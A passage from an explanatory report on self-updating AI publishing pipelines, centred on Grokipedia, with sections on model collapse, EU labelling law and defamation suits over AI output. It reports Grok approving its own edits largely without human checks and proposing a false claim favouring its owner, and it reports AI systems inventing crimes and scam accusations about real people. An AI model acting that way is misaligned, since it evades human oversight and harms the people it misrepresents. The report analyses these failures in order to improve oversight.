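A sample shows how accurate articles were when the checkers read them. If a pipeline also rewrites its old articles, the results start to go out of date as soon as the audit ends. The rewrites also give checkers more to read. If the publisher keeps a year's output of 730,000 articles online and the pipeline revises 1 percent of them each day, it makes 7,300 revisions a day, more than three times the number of new articles.

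A sign-off also loses value with each revision. Suppose a revision introduces an error into a sound article with probability a and removes the error from a faulty one with probability b. After many revisions, the share of faulty articles settles at

a / (a + b),

whatever it was at the start. If a is 2 percent and b is 20 percent, about 9 percent of articles end up faulty. After ten revisions, an article that began with no error has an 8 percent chance of containing one, while an article that began with an error has a 17 percent chance. The first review still makes some difference, but much less than it did on the day of publication. Whether it still counts as human review under the EU's AI Act is a separate question.

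A self-updating pipeline may also use its own output as a source. If another site paraphrases one of the pipeline's articles, the pipeline may later treat the paraphrase as independent confirmation. Grokipedia is the best-documented self-updating pipeline, mainly because outsiders saved copies of its pages and edit records.

### An encyclopedia built on Wikipedia

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared it with a copy of Wikipedia and found that its articles were much longer but much of their content was highly derivative. According to Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites*, more than half the entries largely follow Wikipedia, while Grok, xAI's language model, significantly rewrote a smaller share, often on sensitive subjects, and added less reputable sources.

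Checking a random sample of Grokipedia would therefore mostly measure the work of Wikipedia's volunteers. To judge Grok's work, checkers would have to look at the passages that differ from Wikipedia's. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, did this and found that the new passages lacked references, had citations that did not support them, or introduced misleading or opinionated claims.

DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* cites an analysis in which 85.3 percent of Grokipedia's pages on controversial subjects cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable", compared with 53 percent on Wikipedia. Article length may explain some of this gap, because longer articles have more citations and so more chances to include a bad one. About 6 percent of all Grokipedia's citations, or 2.6 million, were to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally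 unreliable or discourage as "deprecated". That implies roughly 49 citations per article, and if the bad ones were spread at random, about 95 percent of articles would have at least one. Length is a less convincing explanation for the gap in blacklisted sources, which nearly 22 percent of Grokipedia's controversial pages used, compared with 2 percent of Wikipedia's.

### Grok as both author and reviewer

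Readers cannot edit Grokipedia directly. They highlight a passage and suggest a change, and Grok approves or rejects it. In the first few months, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes.

Grok also makes its own suggestions. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, found that these rose sharply in December 2025 and eventually made up more than three quarters of the total. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok accepted two thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people. If both rates applied throughout, Grok both suggested and approved about 74 percent of accepted changes, without human involvement.

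Grok can make reasonable decisions about what belongs in an encyclopedia. For example, it suggested adding to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's page that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the idea because it would "dilute focus on notable events with transient social media engagement". But rejecting a third of its own suggestions does not show that Grok can recognize its own factual errors, which a model checking its own work is prone to miss.

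On 31 January 2026, the day after a new batch of files on Jeffrey Epstein was released, Grok suggested adding to Elon Musk's page that the files had never mentioned Musk. The new batch mentioned him several times. CJR does not report whether Grok accepted the suggestion, so the false claim may never have appeared on the page.

The error favored the site's owner, but that doesn't prove anyone at xAI arranged it. Grok could have picked up the claim on X, Musk's social network, since its edits seemed to draw on trending topics and daily news there. The error could also have reflected Grok's training or instructions. Outsiders can't see enough of the process to tell which. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Musk seemed to be creating a "centrally controlled knowledge production system". The New York Times had earlier found that Musk manipulated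 Grok's chatbot answers in particular cases, so the suspicion has some basis. But a pattern across many pages would be much stronger evidence than one suggestion.

### Accepted edits that became rejected

The first sign of trouble was the loss of Grokipedia's public live feed of edits, which the Tow Center had used to collect its data. An archived copy of the feed from 12 January shows it working, but one from 5 March shows an error page.

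On 14 March, Grok apparently rewrote much of Grokipedia. Each edit suggested by a reader was attached to the exact words the reader had highlighted, and the rewrite seems to have broken many of these links. The software went back through the log and changed accepted suggestions to rejected ones, with the message "Highlighted section not found". DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, discovered this by comparing the log with the Tow Center's saved copy. All ten edits from launch week to the page on the actress Prunella Scales were approved in the saved copy, but nine of them appeared as rejected on the live site, although the article seemed to include the changes.

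Anyone who studied Grok's judgment using only the later log would have got the wrong answer. They might have concluded that Grok was strict with its users, when the software had failed to find a piece of text. They also couldn't have noticed the mistake from the log, because the new status had replaced the old one.

Version control, which programmers use to track changes to code, avoids this problem. It saves each version of a text and records what changed, when and why. If somebody reverses a change, the reversal becomes another entry and the original stays in place. Wikipedia's public page histories work in much the same way. Grokipedia's log mostly tracked suggestions, so it was a poor record of a rewrite that nobody had suggested.

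### A halt that nobody announced

DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, noticed that some suggestions had been pending for more than six weeks. One possible explanation was that Grok was avoiding controversial subjects. To test this, DiResta and Robertson suggested adding to the SpaceX page that the company had gone public, an easily verified fact about one of Musk's companies. That suggestion also went unanswered.

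The researchers then had to work out whether the pipeline or only its log had stopped. Grokipedia publishes no ranking of its pages, so they entered the 10,000 most common words from page titles into its search box and collected the popular pages it suggested. Of the more than 300,000 pages collected, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, with 225,496 suggestions in total. DiResta and Robertson found no decision on any suggestion in the three months before their August report. On the page about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day they were made, and every later suggestion was still pending.

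They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the main text. If the sample had been random, the rule of three would still allow for changes to up to 0.6 percent of pages. It was not random, but archives tend to save well-known pages, which are also the most likely to need updating. Together with the empty log, this is strong evidence that editing had stopped almost completely.

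By then 13,002 suggestions were waiting. New ones were arriving at an average of 216 a week, or only about 3,200 since the halt. If both figures cover the same pages, roughly three quarters of the backlog already existed when decisions stopped on 24 April, and xAI could have noticed the problem earlier from the growing queue. The number of suggestions from Grok itself had also fallen between March and mid-April.

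A surge of low-quality suggestions is unlikely to explain why the updates stopped. Almost all the suggestions were tagged as factual updates, and the system had approved 76.5 percent of those before the halt. xAI may have been preparing a new version, but it made no announcement. The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* notes that xAI did not answer The Verge's questions either.

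DiResta considers the silence a bigger problem than the halt. In the podcast *Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026), she suggests that the site could have told readers that updates had paused while the company rebuilt the model. A printed encyclopedia is also frozen, but it has a date on it. Grokipedia's readers had reason to expect current information because the site had been answering suggestions within minutes. The people who had done most to improve it were also left waiting, among them thirteen users who had made 42.6 percent of all the human suggestions.

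In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) reports that Grokipedia started updating again in late September 2026. Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Only seven of them seemed to be inventions. A second article mixed up his life with that of a baseball coach of the same name. Wikipedia's article about him had no errors and was only 700 words long, compared with Grokipedia's 5,600. However, Adair thought the Wikipedia article emphasized trivial events in his career over larger ones and lacked any criticism of his work. He also credits Grokipedia with finding details that Wikipedia often lacks.

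xAI should improve how Grok writes articles if most of the 32 errors were in the first version, but slow down the revisions if most were added later. Grokipedia shows readers' suggestions and whether Grok approved them, but only a complete page history would show when each error appeared.

### When other systems cite the site

Errors on Grokipedia can reach people who never visit it, because other AI systems cite it. Ahrefs, a search marketing company, counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in those systems' answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many. Ahrefs published its count in March, before the halt, so the count doesn't show how often those systems cited outdated text. They may have cited the site less as it aged. DiResta mentions an observer who saw it drop sharply in search results that summer.

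These systems can make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose Grokipedia gives a wrong date, ChatGPT repeats it, and a blogger copies ChatGPT's answer. If Grok later searches for the date, it may find the blog and treat it as a second source. DiResta came across a possible example while studying the halt. After the researchers published their findings, Grok confirmed on X that edits had stopped in April. Klonick and colleagues discuss whether this confirmation was based on information from xAI or only on the researchers' article, in which case it added no new evidence.

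Fast updates make it easier for a false claim to get in before anyone corrects it. During the Los Angeles mayoral primary, a screenshot of the vote count seemed to show that candidate Spencer Pratt had gained no votes from a batch of about 24,000 ballots. The screenshot was real, but it was taken while the page was partway through an update. For a while, Grok's answers described the claim as true, and they changed after the Associated Press and others explained the mistake. An encyclopedia that approves edits in three minutes could have published the error in that time. A one-day wait for edits about elections, deaths and accusations would have prevented this, but it would also have delayed the news by a day.

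### Training on the output of earlier models

A slower version of the same loop runs through training data. Web pages written by one model become training text for the next, which writes more web pages. Each generation may copy the mistakes of the last and add some of its own.

The best-known experiment is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. They called this degradation over successive generations "model collapse".

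Rare material disappears first, for the same reason that a small audit sample can miss a rare error. If a fact appears in one document in 1,000 and the next model trains on 1,000 documents that the current one writes, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them includes the fact. Later models cannot recover it, because each learns only from the one before. A larger training set protects that fact but leaves rarer ones at risk. In an encyclopedia, these would be facts about minor places and little-known people that few other sources cover.

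The experiment made collapse more likely by discarding the original text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of it in each generation, the models got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, went further and kept everything, adding each generation's output to the original data. For a simple statistical model, they proved that if new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, it grows no faster than

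1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times its starting level in the first case and at most 1.55 times in the second. The difference arises because each new batch makes up a smaller and smaller part of the whole. Experiments with small language models also showed that keeping the old data prevented collapse.

That finding largely answers the prediction that models will inevitably degenerate, but AI-written text can still do harm. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) showed, also for simple statistical models, that when even 1 percent of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can fail to improve the result. The two findings are compatible because an error can stay below a limit without ever falling to zero.

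Tests on larger collections suggest that the kind of synthetic text matters a great deal. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Feiyang Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures. Models trained on one-third web pages reworded by a model and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch did worse when used alone. A model that rewords a page still works from a person's text, as do the Norwegian tools that shorten a reporter's finished story. The study covered only one round of training, so it cannot show what happens over repeated rounds.

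Developers should keep the original text and record where each document came from. English Wikipedia's ban on most AI-generated text helps by keeping a large, regularly updated collection mostly human-written. Keeping old data protects against the gradual loss of variety, but it doesn't remove false claims. If Grokipedia gives the wrong career for someone and a developer saves the page, the error stays in the collection along with everything else.

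### Documents that teach a model how to behave

Developers also use written documents to change how a model behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes attempts to do this at Anthropic with older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. It also helped to train models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well.

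Training directly on cases like those in the test was less successful. It improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge training text by reading it. A reviewer comparing the two kinds of document would probably have found the test-like cases more relevant, and all of them could have been well written and correct. Their weakness appeared only when the researchers examined the trained model in situations unlike those in its training.

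If a model writes 100,000 stories from one set of instructions, people should still read the instructions closely, because a mistake in them can affect every story. They can then read a sample of the stories to see whether the model followed the instructions. But the final check has to be on the trained model, with tests that its developers did not use to choose or write the documents. If the developers revise the documents after every failed audit, the audit gradually becomes part of the training, and they need a new one.

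If the trained model writes or selects documents for its successor, a small misreading of the constitution could pass from one model to the next, even while each generation's documents agree with the previous generation's. Comparing every generation with the original constitution would reveal drift that comparing it only with the previous generation might miss.

### What a few supervisors would need to see

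Three or four people can't read 7,300 revisions a day, but they can respond to alarms if the pipeline keeps the right records. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| What goes wrong | Record to keep | When to alert a person |
|---|---|---|
| Text changes without a record | Every version, with the model, instructions and sources behind it | The text online differs from the last saved version, or more than 1 percent of articles change in a day |
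| The log becomes unreliable | A log that software can add to but not overwrite, with a copy held elsewhere | An old entry differs from the copy |
| Updates stop | The time of the last decision and of each article's last check | A day passes without a decision while suggestions are waiting |
| The owner influences the text | All instructions, and all changes to pages about the owner and its rivals | An instruction mentions the owner, or approval rates differ for similar claims about rivals |
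| Output returns as a source | The origin of each source, as far as anyone can trace it | A new source closely matches one of the pipeline's earlier articles |

The first alarm would have gone off on 14 March if Grok rewrote as many pages as it appears to have done. A publisher could go further and pause large rewrites after 300 articles, so that people can compare the old and new versions before letting the pipeline continue. Even if none of the 300 had got worse, by the rule of three up to 1 percent of the rest could be damaged, which is 60,000 articles on a site with six million. The publisher therefore also needs to keep the old versions, to restore them when someone finds a problem. If it knows which source caused the problem, it can find every article that used that source and correct them together.

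The alarm for stopped updates is the easiest to set up. After the halt, Grokipedia still received about 30 suggestions a day on the pages in the researchers' sample alone. It had once answered most suggestions within minutes, so a day without a decision would have been a clear sign of trouble, more than three months before DiResta and Robertson published their findings.

Alarms can fail too, as Bainbridge pointed out about industrial plants. The publisher could test them by submitting a few suggestions each day that it already knows to be correct or false. If the pipeline ignores a correct one, it may have stopped working. If it accepts a false one, its review process may have got worse, and the software has to remove the false claim before readers see it. The suggestion about SpaceX was a test of this kind, although the researchers had to run it from outside.

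xAI's staff may have known all along that Grokipedia had stopped, in which case an internal alarm would have told them nothing new. Readers needed a notice on the site and a date on each page showing when the pipeline had last checked it. Owner influence is even harder to leave to the company's own supervisors, because they work for the owner. An outside group could compare how often Grok accepts equally well-sourced criticism of Musk and of other executives, but it would need a complete log to do so, and a copy that xAI could not alter.

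## Who answers in law for text that no person reviewed

A complete log can prove that nobody read an article before it went online. In the European Union, the publisher may then have to tell readers that AI wrote it. Liability for a false article that harms somebody is a separate question, which courts in Germany and the United States have only begun to decide.

### When a publisher must label AI text

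Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers text that an AI system has written or altered and that somebody publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. Whoever uses the system must disclose that AI wrote or altered the text. The main exception is for text that has undergone human review or editorial control, if a person or organization also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A narrower exception covers uses authorized by law for fighting crime.

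The Act therefore does not require a publisher to review its articles, and one that puts out 2,000 unread articles a day can comply by labelling them. Reviewing an article only lets the publisher leave the label off, which is valuable if readers trust labelled text less.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. They interpret matters of public interest to include politics, the courts, public health and consumer safety, as well as any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

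Most of the articles in the running example would fall under the rule. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, so council reports clearly count. Company results and research summaries probably do too. Product guides are less certain, because the Commission excludes product descriptions unless they make claims about subjects such as health or safety.

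Many other automated pipelines fall outside the rule. Internal company documents do because they are not published, and the Commission excludes a consultant's advice to a client and a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. Politico's Report-Builder, one of the two products in the union's arbitration, might be excluded for the same reason, since it wrote each report for a single subscriber. Text written to train AI models is also outside the rule unless the developer publishes it.

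### What counts as review

The Commission defines human review as the deliberate examination of a text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgment. They must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body has the authority to approve, change or reject the substance, and uses that authority.

Checking spelling or grammar, having an editorial policy, running an automated review, or quickly approving text without engaging with its content is not enough to avoid the need for a label. The Commission's examples of articles that need one include those that one AI system writes and another reviews and edits, before a human editor gives them a superficial grammar check. The review by the Los Angeles Times editor who released Quakebot's three false earthquake reports would probably not be enough either.

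Redazione Zero leaves all its checking to AI reviewers, so it presumably has to label its articles even if those reviewers miss very few errors. Supporters of AI review could fairly object that this sometimes favors the less accurate checker. The Commission sets no minimum catch rate for people, so a reviewer who missed 41 percent of fabrications, as Takano did with the résumés, could still qualify after seriously trying to check the facts.

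The exemption is easier to defend as a rule about accountability. AI still wrote the article after an editor checks it, but someone has now examined it and someone answers for it. The second condition, editorial responsibility, means holding ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. An individual, an editorial board or a company can hold it. The public should be able to find the holder's name or function and contact details easily, for example in a website's legal information.

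### Labels on the 2,000 articles

The publisher can leave the labels off all 2,000 articles if it employs 100 reviewers who spend 15 minutes on each one. If ten reviewers skim them all instead, the publisher would have trouble showing that anyone checked the facts, and leaving off the labels would probably break the rule for most of its output.

Under the risk-based scheme, the publisher must label any of its 1,730 unread articles that concern matters of public interest. If its checkers read the 120 articles in the audit samples only after publication, it must label many of those too, because the label has to be there when a reader first sees the text. Only the 150 high-risk articles, which a person reads before publication, are clearly exempt.

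I think a publisher would fail if it argued that its editors' control of the whole pipeline counts as editorial control, though the Court of Justice could decide otherwise. No person has read the text, and the Commission rejects both policies and automated checks as substitutes for human review. The argument has some support, because the guidelines let media companies rely on their existing editorial processes, and the editor-in-chief of an ordinary newspaper does not read every story either. But somebody else at the newspaper has usually read the stories that the editor-in-chief skips.

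In the earlier example, the AI reviewer held back 224 articles a day as suspicious for people to check and passed the other 1,776. Oddly, the suspicious articles can appear without a label once a person has checked and approved them, while those the AI passed need one. Readers who take the label as a warning about accuracy could easily be misled.

A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A small publisher with a turnover of €20 million could therefore pay at most €600,000, and a media group with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €30 million. Authorities must take the seriousness of the violation into account, so the fine for a few missing labels should be far smaller.

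Anyone can complain to the national authorities that enforce the rule. A publisher can sign a voluntary code of practice, released on 10 June 2026, to help show that it complies. If the Commission has assessed the code as adequate, authorities will focus on whether signatories follow it, and may reduce fines for those that do. Companies that do not sign have to prove compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. A publisher's most useful proof would be a record of who read each article, for how long, which sources they opened and what they changed.

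### When AI changes an approved article

If AI makes a substantive change to an article after the editor signs it off, the exemption from labelling no longer applies. The European Commission treats the changed text as AI-generated, whether the system modified it, added to it or reworded it. If an editor approves an article on Monday and the pipeline makes such a change on Thursday, the article needs a label from Thursday unless a person reviews the new version.

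Suppose a person properly reviews every article before publication, and a self-updating pipeline then makes substantive changes to a random 1 percent of all articles each day. After 69 days, half of the articles originally reviewed will have changed. After a year, only about 2.5 percent (0.99³⁶⁵) will remain as the reviewer approved them. Despite 500 hours of review a day, the publisher would still have to label nearly all of its older public-interest articles.

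The simplest solution is for the software to add the label whenever AI changes an approved article, and remove it when a person approves the new version. Spelling corrections could be an exception. AI rewording meant to preserve the facts is a less clear case, because the guidelines mention rewording but cancel the exemption only for "substantive" changes. A publisher would be safer treating every rewording as substantive, since a model can drop a qualifier when it rewords a text.

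Publishers do not have to label AI-written text that they published before 2 August 2026. Grokipedia's articles had apparently not changed since April, so they would have been exempt on that date. When updates resumed in late September, new and substantially revised articles on matters of public interest presumably came under the rule. xAI is an American company, but the rule also covers foreign companies that knowingly distribute such text in the EU. The notice "fact-checked by Grok" may not satisfy the rule, because it identifies Grok as the article's checker but not as its author.

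### The false scam warning in Munich

Labeling text as AI-generated does not reduce a publisher's liability for false statements in it. Google learned this with AI Overviews, its summaries that appear with search results and are labeled as AI.

In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publishing house's online shop together with the German word for "scam" produced an AI overview that began with "yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. According to the overview, the company was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name to avoid being traced. A second overview, six days later, added the claim that it billed people after phone calls that had never happened. Google's AI had confused the company with other businesses and cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

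The publisher and one of its subsidiaries complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled in the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By then different overviews had begun to appear, including one with a warning to users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious companies.

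On 28 May, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims. Each violation of the order can cost up to €250,000. The order was an interim injunction, which stops a harmful statement while a dispute continues, so the court did not award damages. The publisher also did not have to prove that Google was at fault.

German courts usually treat a search engine as an intermediary for other people's statements, so it has to act only when somebody reports an obvious violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood in this case ordinary but the theory of liability unusual, because the court treated the overview as Google's own statement.

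Its reasons were that the overview answered the question in its own words, arranged the answer under its own headings, advised readers what to do and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Another reason was that Google had chosen to offer the AI and only Google could influence how it worked.

The court also found that the usual reasons for protecting search engines did not apply to AI Overviews. Those reasons are that a search engine cannot investigate every page that strangers put online, and that the internet would be almost unusable without search. But Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it, and the court found it "certainly capable of verifying the content", as translated in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. People can also search the internet perfectly well without overviews.

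If Google had been only an intermediary, the publisher would have had nobody to sue over many of the claims. The owners of the linked pages had never made those claims, and Google would have had to act only on obvious violations. The court considered this an unacceptable gap in protection.

Google argued that sensible users know AI can be wrong and can follow the links to check. The court accepted that users may be able to check but held that this does not excuse a false statement. It compared users to people who read only the headlines on a newspaper's front page. The overview made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to look further. The court added that the overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link. This last point is hard for Google to answer, since it offers overviews to save people that work.

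Google also pointed out that the offending text had disappeared. That was not enough, because its algorithms could produce the same claims again and it had not promised to prevent this, with a penalty if it failed. A self-updating pipeline could likewise restore a deleted libel if it found the same bad source again. To prevent this, the publisher would need to keep a list of withdrawn claims and check every later revision against it.

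The AI Act did not affect the outcome. The court noted that the Act gives people a way to complain to the authorities but leaves their other legal remedies intact. Someone libelled in an unlabelled article could therefore report the missing label and also sue for libel.

### How far the Munich ruling reaches

The judges suggested that Google might have to check a particular overview only after somebody complained about it, but they did not need to decide this because the publisher had complained twice. The ruling is therefore stronger authority on how a company must respond to complaints than on what it must check beforehand. The duty to check after a complaint is not limited to obvious violations, unlike the duty under the older rule for search results.

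The ruling may not last. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would challenge it. A Berlin court had taken a different view on 1 June, in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. It refused to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial statements, because it held that users understand them as drawn from other people's websites and that the operator merely provides the technical means.

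The two decisions do not directly contradict each other, because a summary can be defamatory without being advertising. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm analysis, prefers the Berlin approach. It argues that treating every generated answer as the operator's own could make companies block too much. It also cites the EU's code of practice, which does not treat model makers as having written everything their models produce. The second argument is weak, since there is no reason for a code about labelling to settle who is liable for libel.

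Even the Berlin approach would offer little help to the publisher with 2,000 articles a day. Google could argue that it was helping people find other websites, but the publisher chooses the sources, runs the pipeline and presents the result as its own journalism. It also has the council minutes or company accounts it could have checked the text against, so the Munich court's reasoning would apply more strongly to it than to Google.

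### American defamation law

American websites usually rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating them as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so a newspaper is generally not liable for a reader's comment under an article. The law does not protect content that the site helped create. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, explains why it offers no protection for AI-generated content. The lack of protection is even clearer for a publisher whose own pipeline wrote the articles.

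In an early test of such claims, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the contractor. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, so the mistake was much like the one in Munich. A private business normally has to show only that the defendant was negligent, meaning that it did not take reasonable care, while a public figure has to prove much more.

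That higher standard is central to a later case against Google by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Starbuck complains of 22 statements that Google's AI generated between August and October 2025, which claimed that he had been convicted of assault, had shot a man in the leg and had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. Google did not argue that any of the statements was true. Its motion to dismiss did not rely on Section 230, and it assumed for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the decision does not settle either issue.

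At this stage, a claim in Delaware only has to be possible, which is a very low bar. Part of Starbuck's evidence that other people saw the statements was the chatbot's own output, which said it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck wanted the court to believe the chatbot about this and nothing else. That objection is fair, because a chatbot can invent a number as easily as it can invent a criminal conviction, but the judge had to assume that the figure might be right. Starbuck also described two people who had asked about the claims in person, which is more convincing evidence.

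### Whose mind counts when nobody read the text

As a public figure, Starbuck has to prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to prove this about the people in it who were responsible for the publication.

An editor who reads a false accusation, doubts it and publishes it anyway may have acted recklessly. If nobody reads the article before publication, nobody at the publisher has doubts about the accusation. A politician might then find it harder to sue over an unread article than over a carelessly reviewed one, although the harm is the same. That would give publishers an incentive not to review articles.

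Starbuck's lawyers have two ways around this. One is to show that Google deliberately designed its AI to defame people like their client. The chatbot's output supposedly included a statement that it was designed this way, and the judge would not rule that out before the two sides had exchanged evidence. But a model's output about its own design is very weak proof, and Starbuck will need internal documents or testimony to make this convincing.

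The better argument is that Google had been warned. Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024 about false statements by an earlier version of the AI. Google's legal department received letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If those letters identified the false claims and reached the people responsible, Google's failure to stop the claims could count as evidence of malice. The judge had not seen the letters, so this also remains to be proved. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck had earlier brought a similar case against Meta, then dropped it.

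OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in 2025 after the two sides had exchanged evidence. OpenAI proved that it had warned users about accuracy, and the court found that a reasonable reader in those circumstances would not have believed the statement. There was also no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be false. Adams distinguished the case partly because Google had not yet proved what warnings its users saw.

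A publisher should not expect the same result as a chatbot company from telling readers that "AI can make mistakes". People use a chatbot for many things, including fiction, whereas a news site asks them to believe its articles. If the publisher claimed in court that no reasonable person would believe them, its advertisers and subscribers might doubt that the site was worth paying for.

Private people would probably have a better chance against the publisher than politicians would. They could argue that a company does not take reasonable care if it expects one article in fifty to contain an error and publishes accusations that nobody has read. They could also ask for the publisher's audit results. If the publisher had chosen not to measure its error rate, a jury could reasonably see that as careless too. The publisher's best defence would be evidence that it had read every article accusing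 a named person and acted on what its audits found.

In both countries, a publisher may be able to plead ignorance of one sentence among 2,000 articles, but not after the person it concerns has complained about it. Even an otherwise automated pipeline therefore needs someone who reads complaints quickly and can take an article down.

### New York's two AI bills

New York's FAIR News Act, as introduced, would have required a person to review AI-generated news before publication. The version lawmakers passed in June 2026 only requires news organizations to disclose their use of AI. The publisher would have had to give up most of its 2,000 articles or hire many more reviewers under the original bill, but would just need to add a notice under the version that passed.

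The bill passed the Senate 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1, according to Post Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). It then went to Governor Kathy Hochul with the support of unions representing actors and writers, Manfredi reported in *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* (2026). In early December it was still unclear whether Hochul had signed or vetoed it.

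Hochul vetoed a different AI bill in November that would have required companies to warn users of generative AI that its answers might be inaccurate. Two lawmakers had introduced it after Meta's AI generated false sexual harassment allegations against several state politicians, including both of them. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) includes it among 21 vetoes in a batch of 61 bills.

Hochul objected that the bill covered every generative AI system, including those used for artistic work that nobody takes as fact. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she thought this might violate free-speech protections. Groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies had lobbied against the bill. Yet such warnings might have helped AI companies in court, since Google argues in the Starbuck case that its own warnings count against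 a finding of malice.

The veto is a poor guide to what Hochul will do, or has done, with the FAIR News Act. That bill covers only news, so the objection about artistic work hardly applies, but a law aimed at news organizations raises questions about press freedom. The original version would have raised more serious ones, because requiring editors to review certain articles interferes with their work more than requiring them to add a label.

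### Model maker, operator, publisher and editor

One company makes the model used to write an article, another may run the pipeline, and a third may publish the result. The law sets different duties for each role, and a company that fills several roles takes on the duties of each.

| Role | Labelling under the AI Act | Liability for a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Must make sure that software can detect its systems' output as AI-generated | Clearest when it shows the text to the public itself, as Google did |
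| Pipeline operator | Must label the text if it decides how the AI is used | Likely if the text counts as its own statement |
| Publisher | Must label the text if it controls the use of AI, unless the exemption applies | The most obvious defendant, because it presents the text as its own |
| Editor employed by the publisher | No separate duty | Depends on national law and on what the editor knew or should have known |

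Under the AI Act, the company that develops an AI system is its provider, and the company that uses it is its deployer. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the required machine-readable marking. An online platform that only hosts other people's AI text is neither a provider nor a deployer, and does not have to label that text.

When text is syndicated, the duty to label it and liability for what it says can fall on different companies. If one company uses AI to write a supplement and a newspaper merely prints it, as with "Heat Index", the newspaper may not count as a deployer. The supplier would have to label the text and take reasonable steps, for example in its contracts, to ensure readers see the label. But a newspaper that repeats a libel can usually be sued for it, whoever wrote it first, so it has good reason to check the supplement even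 if it has no duty to label it.

The law is less clear on when a model maker answers for text that a customer publishes. Another Munich decision, LG München I (2025), held the operators of a language model liable for outputs that infringed copyright, because the operators controlled how those outputs came about. Control could pass to a user who provoked the output, but a simple prompt was not enough. By that reasoning, a publisher that asks a model for "an article about the council meeting" leaves more of the control with the model maker than one that supplies the sources and pages of instructions. The case concerned copyright, and the court's register lists an appeal, so courts may not apply its reasoning to defamation.

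The EU's rules protect editors better from fines than from blame. Employees who use AI under their employer's control are not deployers, so the company pays the fine for a missing label. This fits Green's view that the institution should answer for the system it chose. However, the Commission allows an individual to hold editorial responsibility. A publisher could name in its legal notice a junior editor who has no say over how many articles the pipeline produces. That editor would become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they don't control. The person named should at least have the power to stop the pipeline.

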